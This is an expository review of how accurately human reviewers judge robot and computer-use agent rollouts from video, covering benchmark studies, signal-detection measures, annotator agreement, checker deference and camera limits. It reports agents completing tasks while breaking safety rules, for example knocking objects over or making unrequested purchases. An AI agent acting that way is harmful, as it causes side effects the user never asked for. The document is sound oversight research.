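# How Reliably Human Reviewers Detect Unsafe Agent Behavior from Rollout Video

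## What reviewers are asked to do and how their reliability is measured

Reviewers watch a video of a rollout, which is one run of an AI agent from start to stop, and decide whether the agent broke a safety rule. Developers use these verdicts to score agents, train them and test automatic checkers, so a reviewer's mistakes can affect any of these.

Most of the recordings show robots or computer-use agents. The robots run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of risky handling tasks in simulation, such policies sent a robot arm fifteen commands a second in runs of up to 50 to 90 seconds. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues,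 2026) describes such an agent's rollout as a series of screenshots and actions, from a few steps for filling in a form to hundreds for a longer job. Most of those screenshots look alike, and *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists repetitive layouts and small, local cues among the difficulties of judging a run from its video.

### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of reviewers' verdicts is to score a policy. Reviewers watch a set of rollouts, and the share they flag becomes the policy's violation rate. Developers compare this rate across versions, so wrong verdicts may lead them to ship the worse one.

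Verdicts also serve as training labels. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods of judging robot behavior and found that human judgments are regularly used to train cheaper automatic judges. A person may say which of two runs is better, or draw a curve of the robot's progress over the course of the video, and a model learns to produce such judgments. If the person misses a violation, the model is trained to treat that behavior as acceptable.

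Developers of automatic checkers also need human verdicts as reference labels, which they treat as correct when they score the checker. Luo and colleagues gave reviewers 240 videos, each with the safety requirement for its task, hid the automatic result and asked for a "safe" or "unsafe" label. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compares a language model's verdicts with expert labels on 250 computer-use tasks. If a reviewer misses a violation that the checker correctly flags, the flag is scored as a false alarm. Luo and colleagues therefore call their human labels a visual consistency check and warn that brief contacts and small clearance violations may be hard to see in rendered video. Such caveats are unusual. Wan and colleagues observe that studies report agreement with human labels far more often than they report the error rate of those labels.

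Investigators reconstructing an incident already know that something went wrong and need to find out when it began and what led to it. A reviewer's record on routine footage, where most runs may be safe, is probably a poor guide to how well they would reconstruct an incident.

All of these reviewers work from recordings after the run has ended, so they can pause and rewind but cannot intervene. In live supervision, a person watches the agent while it runs and can stop it or take over. Wan and colleagues, for example, describe driving experiments in which a human takes the wheel in unsafe states and the corrections become training examples.

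Bruce, Dwyer and Fox (2022), in *Reliability of live and video-based coding in netball using the NetballStats application*, had two people log the events of eight netball matches live and then twice more from video filmed from much the same position as their seats. They undercounted events when logging live, especially frequent ones such as possessions, and agreed with each other more when working from video. Part of the improvement may come from having already seen the match. Netball events also happen every few seconds, whereas agent violations may be rare, so it is only an inference that reviewers catch more violations from recordings than by watching agents live.

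### Violations and unsafe successes

A constraint violation is an act or state that breaks a stated safety rule, whether or not the task succeeds or harm follows. Suppose a kitchen robot is told to put a plate in a cupboard, and a safety rule forbids it to strike or move any other object. As the robot's arm rises, its elbow brushes a drinking glass on the counter. The glass slides three centimeters towards the edge and rocks, but stays upright. The robot has violated the constraint, even though the glass is unharmed and the plate reaches the cupboard.

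The run contains a violation even though nothing broke and a check of the plate's final position would record a success. Luo and colleagues call such a run an unsafe success. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) classifies every run by whether the task succeeded and whether a violation occurred, which gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Safe failures include runs in which the robot freezes before it reaches the glass, so a policy that often freezes can have a low violation rate without being careful.

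*MANIGUARD* (2026), another robot safety benchmark, labels a whole rollout unsafe at the first violation, so the kitchen robot's rollout would still be unsafe if it pushed the glass back. A "safe" verdict therefore means that no violation occurred at any point in the run. It may also have to cover the seconds after the task succeeds. Luo and colleagues keep their simulation running for five more seconds in case something slides or falls.

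### Hits, misses and false alarms

Reviewers label each rollout "unsafe" or "safe", and each rollout either contains a violation or does not, so there are four possible results. The table shows them for a hypothetical team that reviews 10,000 rollouts, 100 of which contain a violation. The reviewers flag 80% of the rollouts with violations and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Rollout contains a violation | Rollout is safe |
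|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "unsafe" | 80 hits | 495 false alarms |
| Reviewer says "safe" | 20 misses | 9,405 correct rejections |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The hit rate is the share of violations that reviewers flag, here 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe rollouts that reviewers flag, here 5%. Prevalence is the share of reviewed rollouts that contain a violation, here 1%.

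Only 80 of these seemingly competent reviewers' 575 flags are right, about 14%, because there are so many more safe cases than unsafe ones. 5% of the 9,900 safe cases is far more than 80% of the 100 unsafe ones. With prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F, the share of flags that are right is pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

Whether 14% is a problem depends on how the team uses the flags. If a second person checks every flag, that person reviews 575 rollouts instead of 10,000, and those 575 include four fifths of the violations. If the team counts every flag as a violation, it reports a violation rate of 5.75% when the true rate is 1%.

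The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on prevalence. Luo and colleagues built their tasks to provoke violations, and about 70% of runs contained one under the ordinary instructions. At that prevalence, the same two rates would make about 97% of flags correct. The share of correct flags on a benchmark with many violations therefore cannot carry over to ordinary operation, where violations may be rare. The calculation also assumes that reviewers behave the same way at both prevalences, which is doubtful.

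Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The reviewers in the table give the correct verdict on 94.85% of rollouts, but a reviewer who called every rollout safe would be correct on 99%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate of 80% does not explain why reviewers missed the other 20% of unsafe runs. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, offers two explanations. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to the theory. Each rollout gives the reviewer some evidence of a violation, even when the run is safe, as when the robot's elbow passes close to a glass and casts a moving shadow on it. Plotted by strength of evidence, the safe and unsafe runs form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer says "unsafe" whenever the evidence exceeds a personal threshold.

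Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and it measures how well the reviewer separates safe from unsafe behavior. The criterion is the position of the threshold, and it determines how readily the reviewer says "unsafe". *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust the criterion to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. A reviewer who is reprimanded for every false alarm will presumably demand more evidence and miss more unsafe behavior, even if their eyesight and attention haven't changed.

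In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width, and sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the reviewers in the table, this gives 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.49. Criterion is usually measured as the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A reviewer with a higher c wants more evidence before saying "unsafe".

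Now suppose the hit rate drops from 80% to 60% over a month. Either quantity could be responsible.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| After, if only the criterion moved | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 | 0.99 |
| After, if only sensitivity fell | 60% | 14.5% | 1.31 | 0.40 |

The hit rate falls both when reviewers adopt a stricter criterion for flagging and when they lose sensitivity, but only a stricter criterion also lowers the false alarm rate. Clearer instructions about when to flag might correct a shifted criterion, while lost sensitivity calls for better footage, slower viewing or more rest. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that if reviewers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, the rate can hardly fall, so a stricter criterion cannot be distinguished from lower sensitivity. A test set therefore needs enough safe clips that look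 unsafe to produce some false alarms.

A drug-safety study shows how observers' criterion affects the errors they make. Eberhardt, Tekle and colleagues (2025), in *Application of video surveillance in preclinical safety studies in canines*, asked 23 members of staff to look for 13 signs of illness or distress, such as tremors or limping, in 70 video clips of dogs. All but one of the observers passed 5% or fewer of the abnormal clips as normal, but the group recognized only 56% of the normal clips as normal, a false alarm rate of 44%. A team that measured only misses would have thought these observers nearly perfect. The five who were best at recognizing normal behavior missed somewhat more of the abnormal clips, between 3% and 10%. The observers seem to have been reluctant to miss anything, and the researchers interpret the results the same way. However, only 11 of the clips showed normal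 behavior, so the 44% is rough, and observers who saw abnormal dogs in most clips may have come to expect them.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Hit and false alarm rates can be calculated only if someone knows whether each rollout was unsafe. Often nobody does, so teams instead measure how often reviewers give the same verdict. This agreement is easy to measure because it requires only a second reviewer. According to Johnston's *Behavioral Measurement as Centerpiece* (2024), behavior researchers adopted the practice in the 1960s, when human observers replaced laboratory equipment. Johnston objects that comparing observers with one another does not show whether they are accurate.

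For example, if the kitchen robot's arm hides the glass from the camera, two careful reviewers will both say "safe", agreeing perfectly while both being wrong. Ten more reviewers watching the same video would only make the error look better established.

Eberhardt and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy separately. Their observers reached a kappa of 0.70 (agreement corrected for chance) and matched the experts' answer 75% of the time. On four of the 70 clips, most observers contradicted the experts, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong label. In three of these, the majority saw a specific abnormality in a dog that was behaving normally, and in the fourth they mistook tremors for twitches.

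Measuring accuracy requires a reference from outside the group of reviewers. For the dogs, the reference came from technicians' in-person notes, which three experts then confirmed on video. In a simulator, the software's record of positions and contacts can serve as the reference. On real hardware, the reference may have to come from telemetry, which is recorded data other than images, such as joint positions and contact forces.

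### Where a violation can get lost

A hit rate measured on clips with visible, well-defined violations describes only part of the process. If 90% of violations show up in the recording, the rules cover 95% of those, and reviewers flag 80% of the covered ones, the team finds about 68% of all violations, even if it watches every run. The team could miss the kitchen robot's collision with the glass at any of six points.

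1. The recording does not contain it. The arm may block the camera, or the rule may concern something that no camera captures. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, judged 40 runs of a real robot arm from two cameras, and had to leave contact force out of the verdict because the arm had no suitable sensors.
2. The rules do not define it. A rule against breaking things would let the sliding glass pass. Rosset and colleagues found that criteria written before a run often fail to anticipate side effects nobody asked for, such as an agent that buys a warranty along with the product, and they added a separate search for these.
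3. The reviewer does not notice it. Radiology has a way of telling this apart from the next kind of error. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes how Kundel and colleagues tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays and separated abnormalities that the reader never looked at from those the reader glanced at without recognizing.
4. The reviewer notices it and misjudges it, perhaps deciding that the glass only wobbled. In the X-ray work this was the largest group. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts failures of search at about 30% of errors, failures of recognition at 25% and wrong decisions at 45%. Those were still images, so the proportions for video of agents may well differ.
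5. Other reviewers outvote the one who saw it, or the team discards the disputed case. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, had two people judge 216 text records of runs and scored its automatic judge only on the 210 where they agreed. The judge matched them on 202 of those, or 96%. The six omitted records are likely to be among the hardest.
6. Nobody watches that rollout. The experiments of Luo and colleagues comprise about 35,000 runs by their stated design, and people checked 240 of them, less than 1%. For computer-use agents the burden per run can be heavier, since, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out, one run may extend over hundreds of steps.

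## What has been measured on robots and computer-use agents

Most studies of people reviewing AI agents cover the stage where someone watches the recording and gives a verdict. They usually measure only how often reviewers agree, but SafeStage also includes a simulator's record that can be used to score its reviewers.

### Reviewers scored against a simulator

For SafeStage, Luo and colleagues built 97 tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with a hazard that the robot can trigger while still doing what it was told. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, and a white bottle is resting on the can. If the robot simply picks up the can, the bottle falls but the can still reaches the plate, which makes the run an unsafe success.

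The simulator records the position of every object, and software uses these records to decide whether the hazard occurred. In the coffee can task, it flags the run if the can starts to move before the robot has dealt with the bottle. In other tasks, it checks for contact with protected objects or too little clearance while the robot is moving, or for objects that slide, tip or fall after the task is complete. People reviewed 240 videos, 80 for each of these three kinds of hazard.

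The paper scores the simulator's software against human verdicts. People agreed with 95.81% of the software's flags, and the software caught 98.77% of the videos that people called unsafe. With 240 videos, these percentages correspond to whole numbers of clips, so people can also be scored against the software.

| When the hazard arises | Violations according to the simulator | Missed by people | Safe runs according to the simulator | Flagged by people |
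|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target moves | 75 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| During the movement | 57 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| After the task succeeds | 35 | 2 | 45 | 1 |
| All videos | 167 | 7 | 73 | 2 |

People missed 4.2% of the violations and flagged 2.7% of the safe runs. Their sensitivity, d′, was about 3.65, well above the 2.49 of the hypothetical team in the previous section, and their criterion was close to neutral. These rates are rough because they depend on only nine disagreements between people and the software. If the clips are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 8% for misses and 1% to 9% for false alarms. Some of the nine disagreements may be the software's mistakes, since its verdicts depend on how faithful the simulation is.

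Reviewers on an ordinary project will probably do worse. Each SafeStage video came with the safety requirement for its task, so a reviewer of the coffee can video had reason to watch the bottle. A reviewer with only a general rule against disturbing other objects would have to watch everything on the table.

Violations were also common, appearing in about 70% of the videos, which gave reviewers reason to keep looking for them. If 1% of videos contained violations, only about 26% of reviewers' flags would be correct, even with the same hit and false alarm rates.

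The choice of thresholds also helped keep the miss rate down. Luo and colleagues set how much contact or movement counts as a violation. Their software ignores a contact unless it exceeds 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-gram object, and lasts for several frames. The reference therefore leaves out the briefest touches, which people probably miss most often. A stricter threshold could raise the miss rate even if the reviewers' judgments stayed the same.

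SafeStage also shows that task completion is a poor indicator of safety. Under the ordinary instructions, the robots completed 33.74% of their runs, but 23.90% of all runs were completed with a safety violation, so about 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. The share was about 87% for hazards already present at the start, such as the bottle on the can, and about 51% for hazards during the movement. Telling the robot to be careful barely helped, and 70% of successes were still unsafe.

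A reviewer who assumed a run was safe once the can was on the plate would have misjudged most of these successful runs. The reviewers in the study evidently didn't do this often, although the published results don't separate errors on successful runs from errors on failed ones. The reviewers could also see the safety requirement, which may have kept them from focusing on the task's outcome.

### Judging when the danger began

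Sometimes a team needs to know when a run became unsafe, as well as whether it did. If a monitor must stop a robot before it does damage, someone has to decide what counts as stopping it in time. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous for *HomeSafe-Bench*, and two people marked the times of several events in each video. The table compares the times they marked in the 235 videos both accepted as valid. The last column gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in the marked times that comes from real differences between videos. It is 1 if the two annotators always choose the same time.

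| Event | Definition | Average difference between annotators | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The action first heads towards danger | 1.09 s | 0.45 |
| Point of no return | Harm becomes highly probable | 0.80 s | 0.77 |
| Intervention deadline | 200 milliseconds before the point of no return | 0.62 s | 0.80 |
| Impact | The harm occurs | 1.94 s | 0.40 |
| End | The scene settles | 1.33 s | 0.61 |

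Pu and colleagues call the agreement strong, but that description fits the point of no return better than the onset or the impact. The onset is hard to place. For example, a robot carrying a cup towards a laptop looks the same at first whether it is about to spill the drink or put it down safely.

Surprisingly, annotators differed most on the time of impact, which should be the most visible event. A default in the annotation rules may partly explain this. Some videos show a latent hazard, such as a sealed container in a microwave, and end before any accident happens. For these videos, the rules set the impact time to the final frame. If one annotator thinks the accident has happened and the other thinks it is still to come, their times could be several seconds apart. The 1.94-second difference therefore probably reflects disagreement about both when the impact happened and whether it happened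 at all.

The deadline is defined as 200 milliseconds before the point of no return, so the annotators should disagree by exactly the same amount on both. The amounts differ, which suggests that the annotators marked at least some of the deadlines separately.

Of the 438 videos, 238 (54%) went through a second round of annotation. This figure overstates the timing problem, because disagreements about the type or severity of the danger also sent videos back.

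The videos came partly from a simulator and partly from Veo 3.1, an AI video generator. A generated video doesn't show a real robot, so there is no contact log and the annotators' consensus is the only possible reference. Generated objects can also behave strangely when they touch. The team discarded videos that broke basic physical laws, but people may still find it harder to time a contact in the remaining generated videos than in footage of a real robot.

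Differences of about a second between annotators matter a great deal when developers score automatic monitors. In one HomeSafe-Bench video, a robot lowers frozen food into hot oil. The reference annotation puts the onset at 3.6 seconds and the point of no return at 4.0 seconds. A monitor gets full marks only if it raises the alarm between the onset and a deadline 0.2 seconds later. The annotators' average difference on the onset is about one second, five times as long as that window.

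The benchmark labels Claude Opus 4.1's warnings as premature in 67% of the videos. Many of these warnings may really have come too early, but a second annotator might have accepted some of them.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this disagreement in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by discarding videos on which raters disagreed about timing. They generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds based on hospital injury reports. Five raters judged whether the person in each clip was at realistic risk of injury and, if so, the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it. The team kept only clips for which the standard deviation of the raters' times was below one second, which left 287. The raters' agreement on those clips therefore can't show how much people usually differ.

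The clips also had to reach 60% agreement among the five raters. This threshold excludes no clips on a yes-or-no question that all five answer, because at least three will always give the same answer. A clip could pass with three raters seeing a risk of injury and two seeing none.

Even after the selection, the reference times are imprecise. When five raters' times have a standard deviation of one second, their average has a standard error of about 0.45 seconds. One of the paper's measures counts a model's answer as correct if it falls within 0.5 seconds of that average, so for the clips where raters disagreed most, the tolerance is barely larger than the standard error. The raters' task also differed somewhat from a reviewer's, because they were looking for danger to a person and did not have to decide whether an agent had broken a rule.

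### Agreement among experts

Experts reviewing runs by real robots agreed much more closely on whether a task had succeeded. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system for managing the data that robots learn from. To test it, two experts independently reviewed 500 runs from 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening drawers, using the video and the robot's logs. They agreed on the outcome in 97% of runs, on whether to use the run for training in 98%, and on the phase of the task in which the main failure occurred in 91%. As in HomeSafe-Bench, identifying when a problem occurred seems to be harder than noticing it.

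These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how well reviewers detect violations. The final frames usually show whether one block is on top of another. The experts also marked safety and risk flags, which is much closer to what a safety reviewer does, but the agreement figures do not cover those flags. The final labels are the experts' own consensus, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy.

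*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot decisions, sets the harder task of choosing the robot's proper response. Each example shows one still frame, or a sequence of two to eight, from a generated video. The options are to carry on, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions, and the sequences add recovering from a failure and calling a human. Three experts who had not seen the reference answers labeled 320 examples. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for single frames and 0.81 for sequences, and the majority matched the reference in 94.0% and 91.7% of cases, respectively. The majority chose a different response in the other 22 examples.

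Some of these 22 may not be errors. In about a tenth of the examples, the experts accepted more than one response. This happened most often when the reference response was to ask for clarification, and hardly ever when it was to refuse or carry on. For example, if a robot is about to carry a full glass past a laptop, two careful people might both notice the danger, but one might want the robot to take a wider path and the other might want it to ask first. A reviewer who only has to say "safe" or "unsafe" would not face this choice, but would still have to decide how close to the laptop is too close.

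The same study also had two experts grade AI models' answers, this time with reference answers and explicit criteria. They agreed on 99% of the 400 answers. Grading a written answer is different from judging a scene, so the comparison is loose, but like the SafeStage results, it suggests that people are very consistent when they know exactly what to check.

*EmbodiSafety* also used unusually clear material. Its selection process excluded frames that were blurred or in which an important object was hidden, and a later review removed 65 of the 1,697 candidate examples. Reviewers of ordinary rollouts have to work with whatever the camera recorded, including any blurred or obstructed frames.

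### Computer-use agents

The verdicts on computer-use agents are less consistent. Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labeled runs, to test their automatic checker, the Universal Verifier. This language model system lists criteria for each task and searches the screenshots for evidence on each one. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labeled 140 of them, and outside annotators labeled another 106, with at least two people per run. The outside annotators first practiced on ten runs with known answers.

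Annotators judged each run on outcome, meaning whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and on process, meaning how well the agent carried out each part of the task. An agent that finds the right product but cannot get past a login wall does well on process and fails on outcome.

The outside annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 on outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 on process. The experts in *RoboLineage* reached 0.86 on a combined label for outcome, failure phase and use in training. Web tasks leave more room for interpretation than stacking blocks does. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a task is done if the user asked for a table through one booking site and the agent booked it through another. Rosset and colleagues told annotators to go by the user's main purpose, but people can still disagree about what that was. The team also converted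 process scores to pass or fail at 0.8, so two annotators who give 0.79 and 0.81 end up with opposite labels even though they nearly agree.

Neither question is specifically about safety. The closest link is that an unrequested side effect, such as an extra purchase, normally makes the outcome a failure, so a reviewer who misses the purchase will also pass the run on outcome.

The two LPS-Bench annotators mentioned earlier agreed on 97% of their records, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the kappas above because it isn't corrected for chance. They were also reading text, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice the same violations in a screen recording.

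A larger collection, AgentRewardBench, contains 1,302 runs by web agents with expert labels for success, side effects and repetitive behavior. Its annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues later rejudged 30 runs that these experts had labeled successful, using their own guidelines, and considered 8 of them failures.

That is 27%, with a confidence interval from about 14% to 44%. The second group applied its own definition of success, and a stricter definition would produce failures even if everyone had seen the same things, so this figure is not the original experts' error rate. The re-check also covered only runs labeled as successes, so it could not find successes that the experts had wrongly labeled as failures. A developer who treats the original labels as correct would penalize an automatic checker for marking any of those eight runs as a failure.

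### Correction or deference

The outside annotators in CUAVerifierBench judged each run twice. They first saw the task, the criteria and the agent's run. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. In the second round, 16.6% of their outcome verdicts changed, nearly all from success to failure.

Rosset and colleagues interpret the changes to mean that the checker found failures the annotators had missed. For example, a person who is pointed to the right screenshot may see at once that the agent chose the wrong date.

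If the changes are right, they also give a rough idea of how much the annotators had missed. The published error rates imply that the annotators passed about 40% of the runs at first and about 23% after seeing the checker's verdict. By that estimate, they initially passed around a fifth of the runs they later considered failures. This figure covers failures of all kinds, so it is not a miss rate for safety violations, but it is far higher than the 4% in SafeStage, where reviewers knew what to look for.

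The other possibility is that some annotators deferred to the checker's confident verdicts. Nearly all the changes went from success to failure, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. The checker is stricter than the annotators, so most of their disagreements are over runs that the annotators passed and the checker failed. Annotators would mostly change their verdicts in that direction whether they had deferred to the checker or learned something.

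There is some evidence that annotators did not always defer to the checker. Of the runs they still called successful after seeing its verdict, the checker had failed 35%.

However, some annotators who followed the checker's failure verdicts may have been wrong to do so. In the 140 runs labeled by in-house experts, the checker marked as failures 32% of the runs that the experts had passed. The published rates imply that about three in ten of its failure verdicts contradicted the experts. Either the experts missed many failures or the checker is too harsh. If it is too harsh, some of the outside annotators probably abandoned correct verdicts.

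Both explanations are probably partly right, with correction accounting for more of the changes, since the annotators could compare the checker's claims with the run. The study doesn't show how much was correction. It also had no group that reviewed the run a second time without the checker's verdict, and some people would presumably have changed their minds anyway. A better test would include some wrong verdicts with plausible explanations and count how many annotators accepted them. Researchers could also compare the changed verdicts with a website's records, where these show what the agent ordered or booked.

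### Human labels as the standard or as a check

These studies differ in how they use human labels. Rosset and colleagues define a checker's quality as its agreement with an ideal human judge, and use annotators as a stand-in for that judge. Luo and colleagues use people only to confirm that the software's verdicts look right on video. Of the nine SafeStage clips on which people and the software disagreed, the software alone reported a violation in seven and people alone reported one in two. Whether the software or the people were wrong about these clips depends on whether the standard is human judgment or the simulator.

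The case for human labels is strongest when the question is what people want. No instrument can measure whether a reasonable user would accept a table booked through a different website. People can also notice dangers that the software doesn't check for. Each SafeStage task has software for only one kind of hazard, so if the robot avoids the bottle but knocks over something else, the official verdict may still be "safe". People also choose the software's thresholds, so its verdicts depend on human judgment too.

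Annotators make mistakes, and high agreement can hide how many. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Experts disagreed 10.7% of the time in AgentRewardBench, which implies an error rate of at least about 5% if all the labels were yes or no. The disagreement rate doesn't give a corresponding maximum, because cases where both annotators are wrong count as agreement. Wan and colleagues observed that studies seldom report the error rate of their human labels, so readers usually can't tell how far it exceeds the minimum.

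An automatic checker's agreement with people also varies widely with the choice of people and tasks. WebVoyager, an older checker for web agents, had a kappa of 0.70 with the human labels in its original test. In CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues measured 0.31 on one set of runs and 0.13 on the other. The language model inside the checker, the agent and the tasks were also different, so the human labels are only one possible cause of the drop. Still, a developer who had relied on the 0.70 figure would have expected a far better checker.

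The Universal Verifier's own results have a similar weakness. The claim that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another rests on a kappa of 0.58 for outcomes. The kappa was 0.39 when annotators had not yet seen the verifier's verdicts, below the range for pairs of annotators, and 0.63 after they had seen them. The lower figure is the safer one to use because the verdicts could not have influenced those labels.

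Safety review probably works better when it separates what happened from whether it was acceptable. Many constraint violations involve a physical or digital fact, such as whether the robot touched the glass or the agent deleted a file. Where telemetry or a simulator records that fact, the record should be the reference. People should judge whether the contact was acceptable, or whether the user would have minded losing the file, and they can judge this better once they know what happened.

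## What the recording can and cannot show

Even a perfect reviewer cannot find an event that left no trace in the recording. A camera records from one position, at a limited resolution and a fixed frame rate, and each of these limits caps the hit rate. Pausing, replaying or slowing the video doesn't raise the cap, because it doesn't add frames or reveal hidden surfaces.

### Camera position, resolution and blur

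In the kitchen example, the robot's elbow passes a glass on the counter, and the reviewer has to judge whether the elbow touched it. A camera shows the full width of the gap between them only from the side. If the line of sight makes an angle θ with the gap, a gap of width g looks g sin θ wide, so a two-centimeter gap looks one centimeter wide at 30 degrees. A camera that looks straight along the gap shows the elbow overlapping the glass whether or not they touch. The elbow may also hide the glass completely. A second camera at right angles to the first helps with both problems, unless the arm blocks both views at once.

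Resolution limits how small a gap the video can show. If a camera spreads 1.2 meters of counter across 640 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.9 millimeters, so a one-millimeter gap will probably not show. At 1,920 pixels, each pixel covers about 0.6 millimeters. A team that lowers the resolution of its videos to save storage loses this detail.

Moving objects also blur, because they travel some distance while the shutter is open for each frame. With an exposure of one sixtieth of a second, an elbow moving at half a meter per second blurs across 8 millimeters, or more than four pixels in the smaller image. A shorter exposure gives a sharper picture but needs more light, and the camera still records nothing between frames.

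### How often a brief event appears in a frame

A contact that lasts at least as long as the frame interval, T, always appears in at least one frame. T is one divided by the frame rate. A shorter contact, lasting a time d, appears with probability d/T if it is equally likely to start at any point between two frames. This is because the wait from the start of the contact to the next frame is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T, and the contact appears in that frame only if the wait is no longer than d.

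The table applies this to a contact of 30 milliseconds.

| Frames per second | Frame interval | Chance that at least one frame catches the contact | Frames during the contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 66.7 ms | 45% | 0 or 1 |
| 30 | 33.3 ms | 90% | 0 or 1 |
| 60 | 16.7 ms | 100% | 1 or 2 |
| 120 | 8.3 ms | 100% | 3 or 4 |

At 15 frames per second, a reviewer who has to see the contact itself will miss at least 55% of such contacts.

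Simulators can register contacts too short for ordinary video to capture reliably. Luo and colleagues' SafeStage simulator computes the physics 120 times a second, while the robot receives 15 commands a second. A video with one frame per command would catch a contact lasting three physics steps (25 milliseconds) 37.5% of the time. This helps explain their warning that brief contacts may be hard to see.

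The formula assumes that contacts and frames are timed independently. In a simulator, the robot's commands and the camera may run on the same clock. Contacts might then tend to start at the same point in the frame interval, and the camera could record nearly all of them or nearly none.

Timing also affects how much a second camera helps. Two cameras that record 15 frames per second at the same instants still have a 45% chance of catching the 30-millisecond contact. If the cameras run independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. If one captures its frames exactly halfway between the other's, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single camera at 30 frames per second.

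Even a frame taken during the contact may not show that the elbow touched the glass, because a still image of a touch looks much like one of an elbow that stops a millimeter short. People usually infer contact from movement, as when the glass jerks or the arm suddenly slows, and a single frame shows no movement. The number of frames guaranteed to fall within a contact is its duration d divided by the time between frames T, rounded down, so guaranteeing three frames of a 30-millisecond contact requires 100 frames per second.

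Many contacts leave evidence that outlasts the contact. In the kitchen example, the glass ends up three centimeters from where it started, and every later frame shows it in its new place. Even a video with a low frame rate would show that something had moved the glass, though perhaps not what. A low frame rate does the most harm when a contact moves nothing, such as when a gripper briefly touches a sterile tray or a person's sleeve.

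### How far things move between frames

Some rules set a minimum distance, such as keeping the arm at least five centimeters from a laptop. In video recorded at 30 frames per second, an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second travels 1.7 centimeters between frames. The last frame before a person reached into the workspace may therefore show the arm up to 1.7 centimeters from where it was at that moment. This error rarely matters for a ten-centimeter rule, but it is larger than the entire distance set by a one-centimeter rule.

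The error is smaller for the arm's closest distance to the laptop. In the worst case, the arm heads straight for the laptop and turns back halfway between two frames, so the video misses half the distance the arm travels between them, or 0.8 centimeters. Two consecutive frames could then each show a gap of 5.5 centimeters even though the arm came within 4.7 centimeters, which breaks the rule. A real arm can't reverse instantly, so the true error will be smaller. If the arm instead passes the laptop in a straight line, five centimeters away at the closest point, the nearest frame shows a gap of less than 5.1 centimeters, so the frame rate hardly matters.

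Blur, resolution and viewing angle add further errors. A verdict is reliable only if the measured distance differs from the limit by more than all the errors combined. For closer cases, reviewers need a "cannot tell" label, because otherwise they will probably mark many of them as safe.

### What football has measured

Football officials have a similar problem with the offside rule. Roughly, an attacker is offside if they are nearer to the goal line than the second-last defender at the moment a teammate plays the ball. To apply the rule from video, an official has to find the moment of the kick and compare two positions to within a few centimeters.

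Mather (2020), in *A step to VAR*, worked out how accurate offside decisions can be when a video assistant referee (VAR) checks them on television footage. The Premier League's broadcast cameras recorded 50 frames per second, and the official chose the first frame that showed the foot touching the ball. Contact could have happened at any time in the preceding 20 milliseconds, so the chosen frame was on average 10 milliseconds late. An attacker running at 20 kilometers per hour moves 5.6 centimeters in that time. Since attackers are usually running towards the goal, the delay makes offside decisions more likely.

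Mather also estimated that each pixel covered about 2.5 centimeters of the pitch and that moving players and balls blurred across about eight pixels, leaving their positions uncertain by perhaps 10 centimeters either way. Mather calculated these figures from the footage, without testing any officials. The same bias should affect people reviewing robot video who mark the first frame in which they see a contact. At 15 frames per second, they will mark it 33 milliseconds late on average, even if they make no mistakes.

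Soltani, a researcher at the University of Bath, found a much larger error in an experiment. Participants watched clips of a pass, identified the moment of the kick and decided whether the receiver was offside. Motion-capture cameras had recorded the true positions and times. Participants placed the kick 132 milliseconds too late on average, according to the university's *Motion capture reveals why VAR in football struggles with offside decisions*. A player running at 20 kilometers per hour covers 73 centimeters in that time.

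At 50 frames per second, the gap between frames could account for at most 20 of the 132 milliseconds. Most of the error must have come from blur or from how people read the images, so a faster camera might not remove it. The Independent's *Scientists explain why VAR is so controversial in football* reports that participants did better with guide lines on the picture and when the camera was at 0 or 90 degrees to the action. In The Conversation's *VAR*, Soltani attributes some of the wrong decisions to how an angled view projects the two players onto the image.

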